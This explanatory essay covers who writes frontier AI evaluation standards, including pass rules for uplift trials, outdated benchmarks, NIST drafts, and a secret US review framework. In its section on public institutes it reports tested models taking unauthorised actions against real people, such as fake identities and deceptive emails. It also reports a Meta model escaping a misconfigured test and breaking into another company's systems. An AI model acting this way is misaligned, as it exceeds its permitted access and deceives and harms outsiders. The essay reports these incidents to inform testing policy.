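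Benchmarks raise a related problem, because their questions are a sample. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduced a report, NIST AI 800-3, on the statistical validity of benchmark tests. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark from generalised accuracy, which may differ and need different calculations. Suppose a standard sets a limit of 75% on a test of dangerous biology knowledge, and a model answers 140 of the 200 questions correctly. Its score on those questions is 70%, under the limit. But if the 200 questions stand for all similar questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%, so the model's accuracy on all such questions may be over the limit.

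The report favours generalised linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can account for some questions being harder than others. These models can estimate uncertainty more precisely if the evaluator specifies them correctly. Two competent analysts may choose different models for the same scores, so an author has another decision to make or leave open.

### Who has to prove the case

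Under the first three rules in the table, a model passes unless the trial produces evidence against it. The fourth rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show that the true rise is below 15 points. An interval that reaches 24 does not show that.

US drug regulators already apply a rule of this kind to generic medicines. The manufacturer must show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original, within set limits, and a study too small to show this does not pass.

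Testing AI models this way could be very expensive. A trial that found the same success rates as the invented one would need about 1,600 people in each group before the top of its confidence interval fell below 15 points. With 100 people in each group and 20 successes in the group without the model, the developer would pass only if the measured rise was 3 points or less. A small company might be unable to afford a large enough trial, and laboratories may not have room for thousands of novices. A model that really added nothing could pass with a much smaller trial.

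The remit of CAISSI, the NIST centre for frontier AI, leans towards requiring evidence of danger. NIST's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, commits it to concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". This wording describes which risks the centre studies, but not how to interpret an uncertain trial. Help with biological weapons can be a demonstrable risk in general even when one model's contribution to it is unclear.

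A draft could also allow a third verdict besides pass and fail: that the trial was too small to tell. This is the most accurate verdict on the invented result, which is compatible with both no effect and a rise well above 15 points. The standard could then require a larger trial, with extra safeguards in place until it finishes. Without such a rule, an inconclusive result helps whichever side does not have the burden of proof.

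### Exceptions after the result

Suppose 33 people had succeeded with the model, so that the model failed the significance rule. The company then discovers that two of them had worked in laboratories, and removes them because they were not novices. That leaves 31 successes out of 98, and the rise is no longer significant. A company whose model had passed would have had no reason to check anyone's background. The exclusion may be fair, but only if someone also checked the people who worked without the model.

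A draft can limit this by requiring testers to decide on exclusions before they see the results. No draft can cover every problem in advance, so someone still needs the power to grant exceptions. If that person works for the developer, the developer can loosen the pass rule whenever it chooses. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. An outside body could decide instead, but guidance alone would not give CAISI that role, since it tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Even if no outside body can veto exceptions, a standard could require the developer to publish each exception, the original result and the reason.

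### NIST's drafts on uplift and benchmarks

CAISSI's draft guidance on uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment, so readers can still ask for changes to any of these choices. They could test the draft on the invented trial. Two evaluators who follow the draft and have the same 20 and 32 successes should reach the same verdict. If one could pass the model and the other fail it, the draft leaves at least one of the choices to whoever runs the trial.

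Leaving some of these choices open can be sensible. How many additional successful attackers a country should tolerate is a political question, and a measurement agency might prefer to leave it to legislators. There is less reason to leave open the minimum size of a trial or the preparation novices receive, because those choices determine whether the result means anything. A draft could also require evaluators to record every open choice before the trial starts, so that others could argue about the pass mark without repeating the experiment.

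According to NIST, the three sections of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmarks, cover defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. None of the section headings mentions a pass mark. NIST says automated benchmarks "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives" but may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources.

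The agency also asked commenters when benchmarks are more or less useful than other kinds of evaluation, and which of the listed practices are established or only emerging. The second question matters for a pass rule because, if the guidance later gains force through courts or contracts, all laboratories could have to follow a practice that few of them have tried.

### Tests built around an organisation's own objectives

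NIST's TEVV-Athlon draft of August 2026 gives organisations more freedom, as it sets out a method for designing a test rather than a test itself. Organisations start from their own objectives and follow four stages to build a customised assessment. In the draft, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. For example, a hospital considering a model that summarises patients' notes might have doctors use it on a set of old cases and run software that looks for missing drug allergies. Both would produce data on how safe the summaries are.

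The draft has to cover systems as different as language models and statistical programs that sort data. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) welcomes it as a useful change of approach for managers who rely on checklists.

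Their argument is strong in the hospital's case. The hospital knows which mistakes would hurt its patients, and it would suffer if it set the pass mark too low. A national threshold for summaries would probably be too strict for some departments and too lax for others. Customised tests are also harder to prepare for than a fixed public test, because a developer cannot train its model on questions each customer writes for itself.

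By contrast, when a developer tests whether its own model helps people make pathogens, most of the harm from a wrong pass would fall on strangers, while the company would bear most of the cost of a delayed release. If the company also chooses the objective, the comparison group and the threshold, it can follow the method carefully and still set its own pass mark. With the invented results, it could choose either of the two rules under which the model passes and give a respectable reason for its choice.

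TechNet, a technology executives' group, told NIST in its letter on the TEVV zero draft that many leading developers were already using "industry-approved and science-backed" methods. Industry approval does little to reassure someone who worries that the industry approves its own results, though the methods may well be good.

Until 6 October, NIST accepted comments on whether any part of the TEVV-Athlon draft needed "clarification, revision, removal, or expansion". Critics could have asked NIST to let an organisation design its own test when it bears the main risk, but to have someone else set the pass mark when the risk falls mostly on outsiders. This change would have kept most of the draft's flexibility.

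Government buyers, rather than developers, could sometimes decide what counts as passing. NIST reports that its frontier AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during federal procurement. A buyer can refuse a model even if it meets the developer's own pass mark. But buyers mainly care whether a product works for them, and an agency buying an office assistant has no particular reason to test whether it helps novices with pathogens.

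NIST also runs its own tests through *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, in which developers volunteer their models and NIST tests them all on the same unseen data, with the same measures and scoring. This prevents a developer from choosing an easy test or training on the answers. The first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, so the programme does not yet offer a ready-made test of dangerous abilities. Common scoring would not decide what score counts as a pass, but it would let outsiders apply their own threshold to every participating model.

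### When a test goes out of date

A pass rule can become more lenient without anyone changing it. The comparison group in the invented trial searches the web, and search engines increasingly answer questions with AI. If a company repeats the trial in 2028, perhaps 30 people will succeed with the web alone. If 40 succeed with the model's help, the rise would be 10 points and the model would pass the 15-point rule. The same model would have failed against the original base rate of 20, because the rise would have been 20 points.

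Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark developers between November 2025 and January 2026, and all five understood that tests become outdated. One pointed to the recent spread of bad advice about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of harmful content could easily miss. Several worried more about test questions leaking into training data and about saturation, when every model scores so well that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between them.

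Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He believed a published question stops being a valid test almost immediately, because developers' training data will soon include it, so he estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing the cost and the lack of incentives. One had intended to maintain a benchmark but lost motivation after hearing nothing about whether anyone used it.

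Interviews with five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' contacts and social media, cannot show how common this is. The five had worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so developers of tests for biology or cyberattacks may behave differently. The claim that people keep using outdated benchmarks comes from Li and colleagues' reading of earlier research, not from the interviews. In that research, people kept citing benchmarks and reusing their data long after the conditions that justified them had changed. Benchmark users have no equivalent of the notices programmers get when software is no longer supported.

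The interviews suggest why nobody sends such a notice. Developers who do not know who uses their benchmark cannot warn those users, and have little reason to keep checking whether it still works. For their own safety decisions, industry participants used red-teaming, user logs and feedback, which they could adapt as products changed, rather than published benchmarks. One participant doubted that a good or bad score on a safety benchmark had any clear consequence beyond letting a company say that its product was fine.

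Writing a benchmark into a standard would attach consequences to its scores and make it harder to abandon. Its developer might stop trusting it within a year, but the standard would still require it until the next revision. Saturation could then make every model pass or every model fail, depending on the test. Models that had all learned to refuse the dangerous requests on a published list would pass, even if some still answered the same requests in different words. If every model could answer a set of dangerous biology questions, they would all fail, and the test would no longer help anyone decide which ones needed the strongest safeguards.

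The simplest remedy is a revision date. The draft could require a review of each test every 12 months, for example, and make someone responsible for it. But a fixed date may come too late if the test leaks, or sooner than necessary if it still works. Li and colleagues therefore want academics and companies to agree on conditions for updating or retiring a benchmark, such as saturation, a change in what people consider harmful, or a growing gap between the test questions and what users ask. They suggest that bodies such as NIST could collect information on who uses each benchmark and pass it to its developers.

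A test would stay useful for longer if part of it were kept secret. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the prompts so that outside experts can judge the test's quality, and hiding the rest so that developers cannot train on them. Someone then has to guard the hidden prompts and replace them when they leak. If the developer guards them, secrecy does not stop that developer from training on them.

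Replacing tests frequently makes scores hard to compare across versions, unless evaluators run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Each replacement also needs a first draft. If the same company supplies it every year because nobody else has the staff, the revision rule gives that company a regular opportunity to change what counts as a pass.

The draft also has to say what happens if a test expires before its replacement is ready. If the old test remains in force, companies may keep passing it after it has stopped measuring anything useful. If the requirement lapses, a company that dislikes testing gains from every delay. If developers may not release new models until a replacement exists, they have a strong reason to help pay for one, but whoever writes the replacement can hold up every release by working slowly.

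## Who is in a position to write the first draft

When a test goes out of date, few organisations could draft a good replacement. The drafter needs access to models and past test results, and specialist staff who can be paid to work on the draft for months. Even a good draft achieves little unless a standards committee, regulator or legislature takes it up. Organisations that hear early that a standard is coming can have a draft ready before others have started.

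The table roughly compares the main candidates. JTC 21 is the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, and TC260 is China's national committee for cybersecurity standards.

| Candidate | Access to models and results | Specialist staff | Time | Forum for its text | Early notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies and their Forum | Full, but each only to its own models | The most | Paid staff | Own policies; otherwise other people's drafts | Often the first to hear |
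| CAISSI | Voluntary agreements with companies | Some | Paid staff, whose priorities the government sets | NIST guidance | Early |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement, sometimes with safeguards off | Many for a public body | Paid staff | Guidance that binds nobody | Early |
| METR and other outside evaluators | By contract or invitation | Few but highly specialised | Depends on donors and clients | None of their own | Varies |
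| JTC 21 | None of its own | Few with frontier experience | Whatever members' employers allow | Standards with legal weight in the EU | Early, because the Commission requests the work |
| TC260 | Through Chinese companies | State institutes and companies | Members' employers pay | Standards that Chinese regulators use | Early |

Companies have nearly everything they need to write a first draft, except a forum that binds anyone else. JTC 21 is a strong forum but has little access to models. Company text therefore has an easy route into public standards, even if no company ever chairs the committee.

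### Companies and their Forum

The Frontier Model Forum turns its members' practices into short papers that others can use. Its preliminary taxonomy of safety evaluations drew on published research and on safety experts from across the Forum. It is too early to say how much of the other reports the Forum offered NIST will remain in the TEVV draft.

The taxonomy is mostly a set of definitions, but one passage makes a policy choice. In it, the Frontier Model Forum recommends that tests of a model's full ability assume a specific attacker rather than one with unlimited resources. This could be someone who misuses the model through its ordinary interface, or who steals it but lacks the computing power or data to train it much further. Assuming a specific attacker makes tests cheaper and their results easier to interpret. But a foreign intelligence service could steal a model and have plenty of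 computing power, and a test built around a weaker thief would be little help in assessing that danger. A security agency writing the same paper might have assumed the attacker was an intelligence service.

The Forum, in turn, took its definition of red-teaming from President Biden's 2023 executive order, so when NIST reads the Forum's papers, it is partly reading the government's own earlier wording.

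### Public institutes

CAISSI, the US centre for frontier AI testing, has the best official outlet of the public institutes, and its draft guidance on uplift is still open for comment. Its independence is less secure, because its officials now report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. A public drafter that answers to politicians may write a stricter or laxer test than its own scientists would choose, and outsiders could not tell this from the draft.

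The US government may lack staff more than it lacks authority. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, complained in June 2026 that the government had done no preparatory work and had not hired the experts it needed to review new models, PYMNTS reported. Khan was criticising the administration that succeeded the one he advised, but CAISI's reliance on agreements with companies points to the same weakness.

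The UK AI Security Institute has unusually deep access to AI companies' models. In July 2026 it tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with internet access and with important safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). The institute is now building stronger network controls, and it could write a well-informed standard for isolating models during tests, partly because its own tests went wrong.

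The institute's most widely used product so far is Inspect, a free program for running evaluations that it released in 2024. Other evaluators, including METR, have adopted it. Inspect works much like a first draft, because busy testers tend to keep its default settings. The institute's written guidance on testing safeguards has no legal force.

More governments are acquiring staff who could write first drafts. Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, in line with a commitment Germany made at Seoul in 2024, according to LawAI. The international network of institutes has already published a joint best-practice document on automated evaluations. Joint drafting would reduce dependence on any one government, but every institute still needs companies to give it access to their models, and most of those companies are American. Conner (2026) notes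 in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside the process knows whether the new US testing framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the British and German institutes could lose the access that makes them credible drafters.

### Evaluators and auditors

METR wrote one of the most successful early drafts, its 2023 account of responsible scaling policies. Most large developers now have a similar policy. METR achieved this with a small staff and no official forum because companies were willing to use its text.

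Depending on AI companies for access limits what evaluators can propose, because an evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its next model has a reason not to draft rules the company would oppose. METR does not take payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free model access and computing credits. Commercial evaluators depend on their clients for income as well as access.

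They also have their own mistakes to worry about. Nolan reports that in 2026 Irregular, a company that runs security tests, misconfigured a test for Meta, and Meta's model got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems. Irregular probably knows more than most governments about how such failures happen, but it would also have an interest in how a standard divided the blame.

Brundage and colleagues wrote the most ambitious draft from would-be auditors. Their 2026 scheme defines four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to catch even deliberate deception. No law yet requires a particular level, but a legislator who wanted mandatory audits could require one of these levels, which is easier than writing an audit standard from scratch.

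### JTC 21 and TC260

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. The existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, was an obvious starting text, but it is mainly about an organisation meeting its own objectives, whereas the Act is meant to protect people's health, safety and rights. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee, JTC 21, therefore wrote a separate standard on quality management, prEN 18286, which went out to national bodies for comment and a vote in October 2025.

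The work ran far behind schedule. To speed it up, CEN and CENELEC decided that same month to let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and to allow publication without a final vote if a draft did well at the enquiry stage. Both measures reduced the wider membership's influence. The drafts requested in 2023 concern high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applicants, while the code of practice covers the testing of frontier models.

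Companies also have some influence in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that more than half of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies. A headcount does not show who wrote which clause, but few small charities can spare someone for years of meetings.

China's requirements are an example of what another drafter might have produced. In October 2023 TC260 released draft safety requirements for generative AI services. The draft required developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a model's answers to a sample had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. TC260 published the final technical document in February 2024 with these figures unchanged, and a national standard followed in 2025.

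The 31 risks are mostly about the content a model produces, including material that threatens state power, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or commercial rights. Discrimination, which was dropped from the EU code's required list, is a whole category here. The Chinese text also specifies pass marks, while NIST leaves them to others. Much of the difference comes from what each government wants, so the comparison does not isolate the power of drafting. But it does show that a competent committee could have written a different list from the one in Western company frameworks. TC260 has since moved closer to that list. Its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control and help with weapons of mass destruction.

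### Companies draft laws

Companies can also skip the standards committees and write proposals for legislators. OpenAI published a policy blueprint in June 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Few legislators are likely to have a view already on how long the wait should last, so they may well bargain from that range.

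David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry has got its regulator to serve it instead of the public. A large company can do this without weakening the rules, and might happily draft strict ones, because they may hurt its smaller rivals more. A required trial costing $5 million would take 0.05% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion a year, but a tenth of the funds of a start-up that has raised $50 million.

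The charge fits some clauses better than others. A government power to block training would apply to Anthropic too, and a waiting period should hold back the company with the strongest model most. The waiting period might also reassure a leading company that its closest rival could not suddenly overtake it. Drafters can protect small firms, as California's legislators did when they limited SB 53's main duties to high-revenue developers.

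Companies argue that nobody else knows enough to write the first draft, and the argument has merit. Only a developer knows how its model behaved during training, which safeguards failed internally, and how long a serious test takes. An outsider without that knowledge may require something impossible or set a test that every model passes. But a company can share what it knows without writing the text, by answering a public drafter's questions or handing over its test records. It also has no special knowledge of how much danger the public should accept.

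### A framework that outsiders cannot read

All these drafters eventually publish their texts, but the US government has not published its 2026 framework for testing frontier models before release and has made some effort to keep it secret.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework designed "with AI developers". In the classified process, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary framework, companies could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NIST, which has a public drafting process, had only a consulting role.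 The order also ruled out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but it is unclear how much AI companies had contributed to it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported the next day that these companies and Meta had yet to see the details. Both reports could be right if the companies commented on an early draft and then waited for the finished text.

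On 4 August, officials went through the White House's AI model evaluation framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026), in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Researchers, allied governments and companies that were not invited learned nothing, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

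Outsiders know the framework's contents only through leaks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. While the government reviewed a model, the company would keep it in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it.

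Excluding open models from the review could help their developers, who avoid the scrutiny, or harm them if customers come to prefer products the government has checked. Nolan found people in the industry who made each argument. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that open-source developers were largely absent from the preview, so they had little chance to say which effect they expected. Nvidia, whose chief executive favours open models, did attend.

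Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the text of the White House AI framework on 7 August and sued four government bodies on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group alleges that officials drafted the framework in secret and are applying it under unknown legal authority. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published. The White House science office then released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

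On 30 October the government refused to release any of the other 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that it did so despite a September agreement with the group. As of the latest reports, from early November, the framework was still secret and there was no sign that a court had ruled on the government's reasons.

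According to the government's list of withheld records, the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under an exemption for classified national security information, yet in August a White House official implied that the text was unclassified, adding that this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it. Officials may have classified some of it since.

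Another 28 records, mostly emails, name the trusted partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a model. The government argues that it must protect these records because the names come from confidential customer lists. If so, the companies supplied the first draft of the partner list through their choice of customers. The earliest of these records dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so the framework may largely describe arrangements that officials and companies had already worked out case by case.

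### What secrecy does to a draft's power

A public draft gives its author an advantage, but it also gives critics a text to criticize. Two Microsoft researchers found the flaw in the NSA's random-number generator because the published standard included the suspicious points. Only a small group can examine the NSA's threshold for covered models this way. Reporters learned that two key terms lacked clear definitions only because someone in the briefings told them.

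Companies inside the circle may not feel free to object. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic works as a threat to every other developer. In the setter model, a company that refuses the framework may end up much worse off than under business as usual, so it will accept terms it dislikes. The Center, which often opposes the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Its inference about motives is plausible, though OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, including a wish to sell to the government.

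Companies without access to the framework have to guess what it says. The investor Tom Chavez said in a declaration filed by Protect Democracy (2026) that in more than 25 years he had never had to make investment decisions under a federal framework that outsiders could not read. A start-up might build a product around early access to a model and then learn that it does not qualify as a trusted partner.

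Secrecy also limits the draft's influence, because state legislators and European committees cannot copy a definition they haven't seen. Earlier texts spread because other drafters copied them, as California and New York did with Biden's computing threshold. Officials can also rewrite a secret text whenever they like, so its first version may not last as long as a published one would, but whoever holds the current copy keeps their discretion over it.

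There are good reasons to hide part of the evaluation process. Developers could train their models to do badly on published benchmark questions, and detailed results might help attackers. Neither reason justifies hiding who decides, how a company can challenge a decision, or roughly which models the rules cover. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a computing or capability screen, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

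### Proposals to spread the drafting

Some proposals would change who writes the first draft, and others would help outsiders challenge it. Paskov and colleagues propose an EU taskforce that would write evaluation standards itself and keep them up to date. It would sit within the bodies created by the AI Act, and developers would commit to supporting its work. Because it would be permanent and public, it would not have to wait for companies to volunteer drafts. Its weak point is recruitment. If nearly everyone who can run frontier tests works for a developer or hopes to, the taskforce would either lack skilled staff or hire people who share the industry's assumptions.

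Kristina Fort proposed in 2024 that national safety institutes lead work on international standards, because they combine technical staff with government authority. The British institute's access supports her proposal, but CAISSI's reporting line to the White House is a reason for caution. One government would find it harder to steer a draft written by several institutes together. In the United States, supporters of the FRONTIER Act want to move oversight to a civilian-led framework. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, one of the act's sponsors, argues that oversight belongs where people can see and question it.

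The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the June order the director of the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They have secure buildings and relevant staff, and AI developers do not pay them. However, several depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they were checking. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. That is probably the easier reform, since publishing criteria reveals nothing about how to attack a system.

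Funding civil society groups would help with their shortage of time and labour. The EU already funds a few organisations, including the consumer group ANEC and the European Trade Union Confederation, to follow standards work, although they have no vote. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended that the EU fund more groups and create a central hub to support them. A grant would pay someone to write replacement clauses instead of a list of complaints. The grant would not give that person a model to test, so it would help more with definitions and lists of risks than with test methods.

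### Whether participation changes the text

The clearest evidence comes from ordinary US regulation. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, 2006) compared the draft and final versions of more than 30 federal rules and examined almost 1,700 comments on them. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. Participation can therefore change a text, but letting everyone comment did not give everyone influence. The study could not cover private meetings held before the drafts appeared, where businesses may have had even more effect.

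In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to California legislators proposing specific amendments to the state's AI bill, SB 1047. The next month, as Anthropic had asked, the legislators dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Other critics had raised similar objections, so the letter may not have been decisive. Still, Anthropic seems to have changed a bill it had not drafted, which suggests that a well-informed critic can have much of a drafter's influence. The civil-society groups that objected to the EU code had less information and fewer staff, and they won back only part of what they wanted on discrimination.

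No one has yet randomly assigned money and model access to civil-society experts and compared the resulting standards. The closest thing to a large trial of wide participation is ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility published in 2010. ISO divided participants into six groups, including industry, labour, consumers and campaigners, and paired experts from richer and poorer countries in its leadership. About 450 experts from 99 countries took part and worked through thousands of comments. They could argue over almost every sentence, but the proposal they started from already contained the most important limit on what the standard could make a company do. ISO had decided before their first meeting that the document would only offer guidance and that no one could be certified against it.
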